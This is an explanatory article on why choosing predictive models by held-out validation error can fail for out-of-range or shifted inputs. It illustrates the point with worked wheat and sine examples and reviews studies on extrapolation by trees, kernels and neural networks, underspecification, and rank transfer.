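# Choosing models by their error on out-of-range inputs, and how this differs from held-out error

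## What does held-out error measure, and which inputs are out of range?

A predictive model is a function, fitted to past examples, that takes some inputs and returns an estimate of an unknown quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the strength of an alloy. People usually fit several candidate models, trying different types, settings and random starting points. Choosing one of them is called model selection, and the usual method is to compare their errors on examples not used in the fitting. This works well when future inputs resemble past ones. But people often want predictions for hotter years or larger molecules than any on record, and the candidate with the smallest measured error can be a bad choice for those predictions.

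### Training, validation and test data

Analysts usually divide their data into training, validation and test sets. They fit every candidate model on the training set, choose the one with the lowest error on the validation set, and measure that model's error on the test set.

Training error would be a poor guide for choosing a model. Shalizi (2016), in *Evaluating Statistical Models*, fits polynomials of degree 0 to 9 to twenty points from a parabola with added noise. Training error falls as the degree rises, because a higher-degree polynomial can reproduce any lower-degree one. But on 20,000 new points from the same source, the quadratic does best and the higher degrees do much worse, because they fitted the noise. Error on validation data shows this overfitting. The separate test set addresses a milder form of the same problem. The model with the lowest validation error usually got there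 partly by luck, so that error tends to be lower than its error on new data.

What validation error estimates has an exact definition. Let P be the probability distribution that produces the examples, and let L(y, f(x)) be the loss when model f predicts f(x) and the truth is y (squared error, for instance). The risk of f is its expected loss on a new draw from P:

R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

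In a random holdout, the analyst sets aside a random part of the data and averages the loss over it, which gives an unbiased estimate of R(f). In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the data at random into k equal parts, usually five or ten, holds out each part in turn, fits on the rest and averages the results. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary least-squares regression this average estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, rather than the error of the model in hand. The usual margins of error can also be too narrow. In one of their simulations, with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

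Both methods need the examples to be independent draws from P and future inputs to come from P too. Shalizi warns about this condition and adds that generalizing well when distributions change is much harder and much less well understood. A million extra validation points from P would make the estimate of R(f) more precise but would still give almost no information about regions where P puts no points. So it makes sense to distinguish in-range error, the error on held-out data from the training distribution, from out-of-range error, the error on inputs outside the region that the training data cover.

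### Several meanings of "out of range"

"Cover" can mean several things. Suppose a model predicts a field's wheat harvest from its mean temperature and yearly rainfall. The training fields fall into three clusters: cool and dry (10–12 °C, 200–300 mm), cool and wet (10–12 °C, 900–1,000 mm), and hot and dry (28–30 °C, 200–300 mm). Their harvests range from 2 to 6 tonnes per hectare. The model is then used to predict the harvests of four new fields.

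| New field | Harvest (t/ha) | Beyond a feature's minimum or maximum | Outside the convex hull | Low training density | Unseen combination of familiar values | Target beyond those seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 35 °C, 250 mm | 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| B: 29 °C, 950 mm | 5 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| C: 18 °C, 500 mm | 4 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| D: 11 °C, 950 mm | 9 | no | no | no | no | yes |

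Checking each feature against its training minimum and maximum takes little compute and identifies field A as out of range. It misses field B, which is hot and wet when every hot training field was dry, because it checks one feature at a time. The convex hull, which is the smallest convex region that contains all the training points, excludes B. In two dimensions, its boundary is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A point x lies in the hull of x₁, …, xₙ if x = Σαᵢxᵢ for some nonnegative weights αᵢ that sum to 1. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) gives a medical example. The patients in a training set are 25 to 60 years old, but the Hispanic patients are all between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient lies outside the hull, although the age and the ethnicity are each within the training range.

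An unseen combination can still fall inside the hull. If the training fields formed a three-by-three grid of temperatures and rainfalls with only the middle cell missing, the middle combination would be new but inside the hull. Categorical inputs cause another difficulty. Yousefzadeh and Cao point out that the hull of a nurse, a farmer and a programmer includes someone who is 20% nurse, 50% farmer and 30% programmer.

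Field C passes the hull test, but no training field comes within five degrees of it. A density definition treats it as out of range because few training points lie nearby. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) points out that a finite sample leaves regions with few or no points even inside the distribution's support (the region where it can produce points), and that estimation is difficult there. Density is a matter of degree, so this definition requires someone to set a threshold.

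Field D looks ordinary by every test on its inputs, but its harvest is beyond any in the training data, perhaps because of a new fertilizer that neither feature records. Nobody can check for this in advance, since the target is what the model has to predict. In some work, though, the purpose is to go beyond the known targets. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, study a protein task called Hydrophobic Core, in which the models train on protein variants of below-median fitness. Even the fittest training variant is less fit than every variant in deployment.

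### The convex hull argument

The textbook definition counts an input as out of range if it lies outside the convex hull of the training set, but this isn't useful for data with many features. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never lies inside the hull of a training set of any realistic size.

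They start from a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. The theorem concerns the limit, but to give a sense of scale, the formula comes to about 11 trillion points at d = 100. A point lies outside the hull exactly when it is further out than every training point in some direction, meaning some weighted mix of the features. There are few ways to be extreme with two features, but so many with thousands that nearly every new point is extreme in some mix.

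Photographs occupy only a thin, curved part of the space of all possible pixel values, but that does not by itself make new ones likely to fall inside the training hull. Balestriero and colleagues tested an extreme case, a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, and found that the number of training points needed to enclose new ones still grew exponentially. That number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, which the bending makes large. They also tested the internal representations of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network that describes each image with 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers, 90% to 95% of the test images in three standard collections lay inside the training hull. When they kept 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and at most 1% for the two collections of photographs.

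These test images come from the same source as the training images, and networks classify them well. So on the hull definition, the ordinary held-out error of an image classifier is already an out-of-range error, and the definition no longer separates the two. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) contains the same observation in an appendix, which says that for data of high intrinsic dimension, generalization requires extrapolation even when the distribution does not change. The better conclusion is that hull membership is the wrong test for such data, not that leaving the training range is harmless. Balestriero and colleagues call for definitions that match how well models generalize.

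Yousefzadeh and Cao would rather keep the hull and measure how far outside it an input lies, and in which features. They accept that a point outside the hull may still be in distribution. A distance carries more information than a yes or no, but there is better evidence that density tracks actual error. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, studied models that predict the energies of atoms and the forces on them. When they described each atom's surroundings by only the two directions of greatest variation in the data, every test point fell inside the training hull. With 10 to 20 directions, which the models needed to reach their best accuracy, almost none did, even in a simulation where the atoms never rearranged themselves. Hull membership therefore gave no information about test error, but the error in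 the predicted forces was higher where the training points around a test point were less dense.

Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025) compare the two definitions in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*. They caution that density values depend on how one represents the inputs, and that the exact relation between density and error varies with the system and the model.

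For a handful of meaningful features, each feature's minimum and maximum, plus the convex hull of the training data, work well enough and are easy to explain. For inputs such as images and molecules, it is better to use a density measure or a named variable (temperature, size, date) whose values in deployment go beyond those in the training data. A loose definition of "out of range" can also lead researchers to overestimate how well their models generalize. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2025) found this problem in materials research, where most tests described as out-of-distribution reflect interpolation.

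### Distribution shift without leaving the range

Distribution shift is any difference between the training and deployment distributions. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) covers one common form, covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes. Covariate shift can occur even when every input stays in range.

In the wheat example, suppose 90% of the training fields are cool and 10% are hot. Model F has an error of 0.1 on cool fields and 0.4 on hot ones, while model G has an error of 0.2 on both. F has the lower held-out error, 0.13 compared with 0.20. But in a district where 90% of the fields are hot, F's error is 0.37 and G's is still 0.20, so G is the better model there, even though the training data include both kinds of field. The analyst could have predicted this by giving more weight to the hot fields in the held-out data. That method doesn't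 work for fields that are both hot and wet, because the held-out data include none.

For the same reason, guarantees about extrapolation tend to take a different form from guarantees about held-out error. *Into the danger zone* (2026), a mathematical study of functions with very many inputs, proves an error bound that holds for any test distribution confined to a specified region. The bound depends on where the region ends but not on how often test inputs fall in each part of it.

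### The size of the error and the order of the candidates

People often confuse the question of how large the error will be in deployment with the question of which candidate will have the smallest error. Ulichney and Coston's method addresses the first by estimating a given model's risk in a new environment before anyone uses it there. The size of the error matters for deciding whether to deploy a model at all, but choosing among candidates requires only their order.

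Even when the data distribution doesn't shift, cross-validation can reliably identify the better of two models while estimating each model's error imprecisely. Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, simulated 1,000 datasets and compared forests with boosting, both of which are built from decision trees. Forests were clearly more accurate, but the two methods' cross-validation errors had almost the same distribution across the simulations. Subtracting one error from the other within each dataset consistently showed that the forest was better. Most of the error in a cross-validation estimate comes from noise in the outcomes, which is the same for every model tested on those outcomes and cancels in the subtraction.

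Ranking models by their error is not always easier than estimating the error itself. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) describes a standard hard case, choosing between the best simple model and a slightly overfitted one, where the difference in error is so small that the chance of a wrong choice does not vanish as the data grow. The method that estimates error best is also not always the best for choosing models. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) cites a 1992 experiment by Breiman and Spector in which holding out one point at a time estimated the error best, but ten-fold cross-validation chose better models.

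Wager's cancellation does not help with out-of-range inputs. Models that agree on held-out data can behave differently on these inputs, which is called underspecification. The extra error therefore often differs between candidates, and subtracting one candidate's error from another's does not remove it.

Rank transfer and selection regret measure how well a choice based on validation loss holds up in deployment. Nagarsekar and colleagues define rank transfer as the Spearman correlation between the candidates' validation losses and their deployment losses. A value of 1 means both losses rank the candidates in the same order, −1 means the order is exactly reversed, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. Selection regret is the deployment error of the chosen candidate minus that of the best candidate available. Here are five invented wheat models with their errors in tonnes per hectare,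 first on held-out data and then in four new regions.

| Model | Held-out | Coast | Valley | Hills | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.9 |
| **Rank transfer** | | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Selection regret** | | 0 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.4 |

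The usual rule picks model 1 every time. On the coast, model 1's error is ten times its held-out error, but it is still the right choice. In the valley, it is the worst of the five. Models 1 to 5 rank 5, 2, 4, 1 and 3 there, against 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on held-out data. The squared differences sum to 30, so Spearman's formula, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), gives a rank correlation of 1 − 180/120 = −0.5. The regret from choosing model 1 in the valley is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

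The hills and the plateau show why one number is not enough. In the hills, the models' held-out ranking changes a lot, but their errors are so close that choosing the wrong model adds almost no error. On the plateau, the ranking stays the same except for one swap at the top, but that swap triples the chosen model's error.

Other authors use different names and scales for regret. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, call it the selection gap and measure it in accuracy. In one of their tests on brain scans, the best available model reached 93.2%, and the best of 13 selection methods that use no deployment labels chose one that reached 85.7%. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, divide regret by the distance between the best and worst candidates, so 0 is the best possible choice and 1 is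 the worst. But they calculate regret from the drop in accuracy between training data and altered images, which can be small simply because a model was poor to begin with.

Computing rank transfer or regret requires labels from the deployment setting, and so does identifying the best candidate, which is called oracle selection. These are therefore ways to study a selection rule after the fact. On the Hydrophobic Core task, Nagarsekar and colleagues trained 48 candidates in each repetition and found a rank transfer of −0.10. The candidate with the lowest validation loss had a mean squared error of 22.92 in deployment, compared with 20.58 for the best candidate. The regret was 2.34, or about 11% of the best candidate's error.

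## Why can models that agree on held-out data disagree outside the training range?

Held-out data test a model only at the inputs they contain. If f is any model and g is any function that is zero throughout the training range, then f and f + g make the same prediction for every input in that range. They therefore have the same error on held-out data from that range, no matter how many points there are. Outside the range they differ by g, which can take any values there. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

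Suppose a model f is trained on inputs in [0, 1]. Let g(x) be 0 for x ≤ 1 and 1000·e^(−1/(x−1)) for x > 1. Because g has derivatives of every order, f + g has no visible join at x = 1. The models f and f + g make the same predictions throughout [0, 1], so held-out data from that range can't distinguish them, but at x = 2 they differ by about 368.

We can choose between them only by assuming something about the true function. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) calls extrapolation ill-posed for this reason. Assuming smoothness is not enough, because g is smooth. A stronger assumption is that the function equals a power series around every point. This rules out g, because a function of this kind that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. But it still allows functions that are tiny in the training range and large outside it. For example, x²⁰/1,000,000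 never exceeds one millionth on [0, 1] but is about 3,500 at x = 3.

Hay and Sharon (2024), in *Function Extrapolation with Neural Networks and Its Application for Manifolds*, write that when an analyst knows only how smooth a function is, the error tends to grow exponentially outside the data, so extrapolation works mainly near the edge of the data. In their own method, they also assume that the function is a combination of known building blocks. They conclude that even with this assumption, the error over the data is usually the wrong quantity to minimize.

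### A worked example

The function g above is contrived, but sensible candidates can also differ in this way. Suppose the true function is sin x and the training data cover [0, 1]. Candidate A is x − x³/6, the first two terms of the power series for sine. Candidate B is 0.98 sin x, which has the right shape but is 2% too small.

A's error is close to x⁵/120, the size of the next term in the series. Its root mean square over [0, 1] is about 1/(120√11), or 0.0025. B's error is 0.02 sin x, and its root mean square over the same interval is 0.02 × 0.522, or 0.0104.

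| Error | A: x − x³/6 | B: 0.98 sin x |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square, [0, 1] | 0.0025 | 0.0104 |
| Maximum absolute, [0, 1] | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| Root mean square, (1, 3] | 0.63 | 0.016 |
| Maximum absolute, (1, 3] | 1.64 | 0.02 |

We would choose A by held-out error, because its error there is about a quarter of B's. On (1, 3], A's error is about 39 times B's, and the selection regret is about 0.61. At x = 3, A predicts −1.5 when the true value is 0.14. More held-out data would only make us more certain of the wrong choice, because A is the better model within the training range.

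Testing slightly outside the training range doesn't help either. A is still the more accurate model until near x = 1.18, where the two errors are equal. If the test points are spread evenly from 1 to some limit, A has the lower root mean square error until the limit reaches about 1.3.

Noise makes it even harder to identify the true function. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) consider an analyst trying to tell which of two functions produced n measurements. The functions have a root mean square difference of ε over the training range, and the measurements have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The paper proves that for any test, the chance of a correct answer is at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ) for at least one of the two functions, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and 100 points, no test can be right more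 than 55% of the time both when the true function is sin x and when it is x − x³/6. Raising that limit to 95% takes about 18,000 points.

Aguilar and colleagues also found reversals like that of A and B in trained neural networks. They built a periodic problem and trained two networks on it, one with inputs at the correct frequency and the other with inputs at a frequency 10% too low. The network with the wrong frequency had the lower in-range error, 0.004 compared with 0.008, but its out-of-range error was 0.258, about 30 times the other network's.

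Held-out data did better in another of their experiments. They fitted sin x with four sets of input features (one periodic, two polynomial and one consisting of x alone) and used cross-validation to choose among them. It chose the periodic features in 81.3% of 300 trials and a polynomial set in the rest. The non-identifiability argument proves that held-out error can fail, but not how often it does.

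### What different kinds of model do beyond the data

Far from the data, a model's predictions depend heavily on the kind of formula it uses. Choosing a kind of formula therefore means assuming something about how the true function continues.

| Model class | Typical predictions far from the data | Accurate there if the true function |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | grow like the highest power | is the same polynomial |
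| Decision trees | stay constant | levels off at the edge of the data |
| Radial kernel | return to a baseline | returns to the same baseline |
| Network with ReLU units, few inputs | follow a straight line along each ray | is straight along each ray |
| Network with tanh or sigmoid units | level off | levels off at the same height |
| Deep network for images or text | often drift to one constant | stays near that constant |

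This disagreement is easiest to explain for polynomials. When x is large, the highest-power term outweighs all the others, and doubling x multiplies a ninth-power term by 512. When Aguilar and colleagues fitted a sparse polynomial to noise-free values of sin x on [−π, π], its error rounded to 0.0% in that range but was above 9,999% on [π, 3π].

A decision tree splits the inputs into cells and predicts the average training target within each cell. The outermost cells extend indefinitely, so every input beyond the data gets the same prediction as inputs at the edge of the data. *Extrapolation is tough for trees!* (freerangestats.info, 2016) demonstrates this with data that follow y = 3 + 0.3x plus noise, with x running from about 1 to 100. A single tree predicts 31 for every x above 84, although the trend reaches 48 at x = 150. Random forests and boosted trees flatten out in the same way, while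 linear regression continues the trend.

A single tree can't predict a value above its largest training target. A random forest averages trees, so it can't either. Boosting adds up trees that correct one another's errors, so its predictions can in principle exceed that value, but they rarely exceed it by much. *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (2026) reports that boosted trees trained on many individual series underpredicted the much larger total of those series by a factor of 30 to 50.

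The effect is sometimes smaller. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) found that gradient boosting departed most at the edges of the range, while random forests and CatBoost, another boosting method, departed much less. Extrapolation had too small an effect to be the only reason for the models' flat response.

Radial kernel methods base each prediction on the distances to the training points. A common form is f(x) = m(x) + Σαᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2ℓ²), where m is a baseline, the xᵢ are training inputs and ℓ sets how quickly their influence fades with distance. At a distance of 3ℓ from the nearest training point, every exponential is at most about 0.011. Further out, the sum approaches zero and the prediction approaches m(x). *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) gives this limit for Gaussian processes, which are kernel models that also estimate uncertainty. As the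 prediction returns to the baseline, the estimated uncertainty rises to its level before training.

### Neural networks

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units, each of which applies an activation function to a weighted sum. The graph of the popular ReLU activation, max(0, z), is two straight lines joined at a kink. A network of ReLU units is therefore made of finitely many linear pieces, so it eventually becomes linear along any ray.

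Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that a network's predictions become nearly linear along rays from the origin soon after the training data end. They proved that for very wide two-layer networks, the slope along any such ray comes within ε of a constant at a distance proportional to 1/ε. They also trained ordinary networks on nonlinear functions, and straight lines fitted to the out-of-range predictions explained more than 99% of the variation in every case.

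These networks can therefore extrapolate a linear function correctly, but only if the training data cover every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant or allowed only negative values, the out-of-range error was much larger. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) adds an exception from the same theory, in which extrapolation is quadratic for out-of-range points very close to the origin.

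Networks with other activations extrapolate differently. Tanh and sigmoid units flatten out for large inputs, and Dakhmouche and Gorji prove that networks built from them approach a constant exponentially fast outside the training interval. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on x² over [−3, 3], and all three fitted the data almost exactly. Beyond x = 3, the ReLU network continued in a straight line and the sigmoid network levelled off in the low twenties.

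The third network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. Each GELU unit is flat on one side, but the network's output grew on both sides because some units were flat on the left and others on the right. Up to x = 6, it followed the parabola more closely than the other two networks did. A similar GELU network predicted about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value was 40,000.

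*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) shows how much the activation function can matter in an engineering problem. Three networks, one each with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid units, fitted two years of data on soil settling under load with training errors of about 2 to 3 mm. When they extrapolated to ten years, the ReLU network's error was 104 mm and the other two had errors of 32 mm. The true curve flattens out, which favoured tanh and sigmoid. ReLU would have had the advantage if the curve had continued in a straight line.

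A small change of architecture can also change how a model extrapolates. Layer normalization rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the data. Without one, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. Bounded predictions can still be wrong, however. In their experiments, networks with layer normalization levelled off even when the true function was a straight line, while the plain ReLU network continued the line.

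Large networks for images and text often follow another pattern. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions generally moved toward the constant prediction with the lowest training loss. For squared error, this is the average training target.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the networks' internal signals. Each layer's weights respond mainly to a few directions in which the training data vary. Unfamiliar inputs have less of their signal in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on constants built into the layers, which add up to roughly the best constant prediction.

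They also report exceptions. When they blurred photographs of faces, a network's age predictions drifted toward the constant, but when they added speckled noise instead, the predictions rose and moved away from it, perhaps because the network treated rough texture as wrinkles.

Rocha and colleagues argue that growth along a line and drift to a constant both occur, but in different settings. In their account, growth occurs in regression networks with few inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalization, and drift occurs in networks with many inputs, normalization layers or outputs that must be probabilities. Normalization can't fully explain the difference, because Kang and colleagues saw the same shrinking signals in networks without it. Another likely reason is that Xu's and Kang's groups moved away from the data in different ways. Xu and colleagues studied inputs with ever larger values,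 whereas a blurred or rotated photograph is unfamiliar without having larger pixel values.

### Underspecification

Even models of the same class can fit the training and held-out data equally well and then disagree elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) used stress tests to expose this problem, called underspecification, in practical systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. When candidates are practically tied on held-out error, small chance differences decide which one the analyst picks. In the sine example, by contrast, held-out error clearly favoured the wrong candidate.

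Physicists have measured the masses of about 2,400 kinds of nucleus and want to predict many more, including some that matter for neutron stars. In *Extrapolating from neural network models*, Pastore and Carnini (2020) trained ReLU networks to predict a nucleus's binding energy per particle from its numbers of protons and neutrons. They trained only on nuclei that physicists have measured, but used energies calculated from two physical models so that they would also know the right answer for unmeasured nuclei. The typical error was about 50 keV (thousand electronvolts) on training data and 100 keV on validation data.

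Pastore and Carnini then trained 100 networks with the same design, each on a different random split of the same data. All reached similar training and validation errors, and their predictions for the measured nuclei were close together. Beyond the heaviest calcium and lead isotopes in the data, the predictions stayed reasonable for a few more neutrons and then spread apart quickly, with the middle 68% soon spanning several hundred keV. The validation errors could not be used to tell which networks were closest to the truth. One network predicted the heavier lead isotopes very well for one of the two physical models, but they attributed this to chance.

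Wide disagreement between models is a useful warning, but close agreement doesn't show that their predictions are right. The band of predictions from the 100 networks contained the true energies but was too wide to be useful. Pastore and Carnini also saved 100 versions of a single network late in its training. These agreed more closely, and their narrower band missed the true values. In a simpler test with x² on [0, 1], even the band from 100 separately trained networks missed the true values beyond x = 1.25. ReLU networks all continue in straight lines outside the training range, so they can all make similar errors.

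Information about the function did help. When Pastore and Carnini gave the network x² as a second input, it did about as well as before on [0, 1] and much better on (1, 2]. *Nuclear mass predictions based on convolutional neural network* (2024) reports a similar result for real nuclei. The networks alone beat an established physical model in the region they learned from, but their predictions fluctuated outside it. A network combined with the physical model did best in both regions. Equation-learning networks, which search for an explicit formula, also build in an assumption about the form of the answer.

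Such assumptions can increase extrapolation error when they don't fit. Dakhmouche and Gorji combined sigmoid subnetworks of different depths to allow more varied shapes. This cut the mean squared extrapolation error for a sine function from 1.172 to 0.082, but for a tanh function, which a standard sigmoid network already suits, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076. A partly correct assumption can even be worse than none. Aguilar and colleagues tested a problem with four interacting periodic inputs. The out-of-range error was 0.353 with no periodic features, but rose to between 0.503 and 0.599 when they supplied the correct periodic features for only some of the inputs.

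## How often does held-out error still pick the best model for new conditions?

Choosing by held-out error often gives the best model for new conditions, or one close to it, but sometimes it works no better than choosing at random. There is no general success rate, because the result depends on what changes in deployment and which candidates the analyst compares.

Let V be a candidate's validation loss, D its deployment loss, and e = D − V the extra loss that the new conditions cause. For any two candidates,

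D₁ − D₂ = (V₁ − V₂) + (e₁ − e₂).

If candidate 1 has a lower validation loss than candidate 2, it will also have a lower loss in deployment unless its loss increases more than candidate 2's and the difference between the increases is larger than the validation gap. If both losses increase by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, however large the increase is.

### Accuracy on the line

The best-known evidence for held-out error comes from image recognition. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models' accuracy on images from the training distribution with their accuracy on images from a different one. It covered variants of two standard photograph collections (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), satellite images, wildlife photographs and computer-generated objects. The two accuracies were strongly correlated across model designs, training settings, amounts of training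 data and lengths of training. The correlation was tighter than existing theory suggested.

The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images. Miller and colleagues offer a possible explanation from a simplified model with normally distributed data, where the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the covariance of the features, meaning how they vary together.

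A strong correlation between validation and deployment accuracy across a wide range of models is weaker evidence that validation accuracy can pick between the best few. Suppose the candidates' validation accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and deployment accuracy rises point for point with validation accuracy, plus random scatter with a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation is 10/√(10² + 1²), or 0.995. Among only the leading candidates, whose validation accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the same scatter gives a correlation of 0.5/√(0.5² + 1²), or 0.45. Validation accuracy would reliably separate good models from bad ones but would often misorder the leading candidates. Those mistakes would usually lower deployment accuracy by only a point or so, because the scatter is small.

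### When the correlation is negative

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found several real datasets on which models with better in-distribution performance did worse out of distribution. Getting the best out-of-distribution performance sometimes meant accepting worse in-distribution performance.

They also identified a problem with the common recommendation to select models by their in-distribution performance and then test only the selected ones on new data. Where performance in and out of distribution is negatively correlated, this discards the best models before anyone can find out that they were better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had already argued in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a method for predicting on new distributions is incomplete without a rule for selecting models.

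In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) review studies that found strong positive, negative or no correlation between held-out error and error under new conditions. They conclude that a validation set from a different distribution is not, in general, a reliable basis for choosing a model.

A standard way to produce a negative correlation is to give models a shortcut that later stops working. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose colours are clues to their labels. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results for two versions of the data in which colour and label are linked in the same direction, and a third in which the link is reversed. Standard methods had high accuracy on the first two and poor accuracy on the third.

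A simplified version shows how this reverses the ranking. Suppose colour gives the right label for 90% of training and validation images but only 10% of deployment images, while shape gives the right label for 75% of both. Each candidate uses colour for a randomly chosen share p of the images and shape for the rest. Its accuracy in percent is then 75 + 15p in validation and 75 − 65p in deployment. As p increases, validation accuracy rises and deployment accuracy falls, so the rank transfer is −1. A candidate that always uses colour has the highest validation accuracy, 90%, but its deployment accuracy is 10%.

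Average accuracy can hide this reversal. Suppose the colour link is reversed for a tenth of the deployment images and unchanged for the rest. Average deployment accuracy is then 0.9(75 + 15p) + 0.1(75 − 65p) = 75 + 7p. This rises with validation accuracy, so the rank transfer over the whole deployment set is 1. But among the reversed images the rank transfer is still −1, and the chosen candidate gets 90% of them wrong. Average accuracy keeps rising with validation accuracy until the reversed share reaches about 19%.

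Likewise, if a benchmark's test data mostly preserve a shortcut, accuracies on the two sets will rise together and models that use the shortcut will look robust. In the Colored MNIST results, accuracy on the worst version was far from the median when the added fourth version had the usual colour link, but much closer when the link was reversed. When an important group can be identified in advance, such as patients from one hospital, it makes sense to calculate rank transfer for that group separately.

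### Eight tests in biology and chemistry

The most direct evidence on choosing among candidate models comes from Nagarsekar and colleagues, whose Hydrophobic Core protein task came up earlier. They ran eight tests. Five were about small molecules, either how easily they pass through a layer of intestinal cells or how readily they dissolve in fat. Two were about proteins, and one was about how cancer cells respond to drugs.

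Each test had 20 or 30 repetitions, and each repetition used 48 new neural networks. The networks differed in learning rate, width, depth and two settings that limit overfitting, dropout and weight decay. Every network trained for 100 passes through the data, and every selection rule chose from the same 48.

On the five molecular tests, rank transfer ranged from 0.44 to 0.77. Nagarsekar and colleagues designed one of these tests to make validation fail. Chemists often test models on molecules with unfamiliar core structures, called scaffolds, but the standard split puts unfamiliar scaffolds in the validation set too, which may help in choosing a model. For this test, they put the unfamiliar scaffolds only in the deployment set and drew the validation molecules from the same pool as the training molecules. Rank transfer on this test was still 0.72.

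The table compares this test with the other three. Errors are median squared errors over the repetitions, excluding networks in which more than half of the units had stopped responding to the inputs.

| Test | New in deployment | Rank transfer | Lowest validation loss | Random candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in fat | scaffolds | 0.72 | 0.495 | 0.535 | 0.477 |
| Drug response | drugs | 0.19 | 0.709 | 0.730 | 0.667 |
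| Amylase (protein) | positions of the mutations | 0.01 | 2.58 | 2.51 | 1.47 |
| Hydrophobic Core (protein) | fitter variants | −0.10 | 22.92 | 23.05 | 20.58 |

For solubility, choosing by validation loss gave about two thirds of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have given. On the other three tests, choosing by validation loss was not statistically distinguishable from choosing at random, even though much better candidates were available.

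The size of the shift does not explain this pattern. In a separate experiment, Nagarsekar and colleagues moved the deployment molecules further from the training molecules in steps. From the smallest shift to the largest, the chosen model's error on the intestinal-cell task rose from 0.354 to 0.834, but rank transfer fell only from 0.52 to 0.40. On the solubility task, the error rose from 0.400 to 0.593 and rank transfer fell from 0.74 to 0.64.

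They also tried to change the ranking by making the deployment data harder. On the drug-response task, they moved the examples with high error for all the models into the deployment set and the easier ones into validation. Rank transfer rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in one repetition and 0.71 in another. The candidates mostly had high error on the same examples, so moving them raised every candidate's loss by a similar amount. This split used the models' own errors, so it isn't a realistic test of deployment, but it does show that harder data doesn't necessarily change the ranking.

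The networks were small and used simple descriptions of each molecule or protein, and their errors on the molecular tasks were well above the best published ones. Large pretrained models might behave differently. On Hydrophobic Core, however, the networks did better than the published baselines, so weak candidates didn't cause the failure there.

### Why low-fitness training data favoured the wrong settings

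In Hydrophobic Core, where the networks train only on the less fit half of the variants, the networks that did best in deployment typically had about twice the learning rate and four times the width of those that did best in validation, and used less dropout and weight decay. The differences in learning rate and width were consistent across repetitions. The molecular tests showed no comparable differences.

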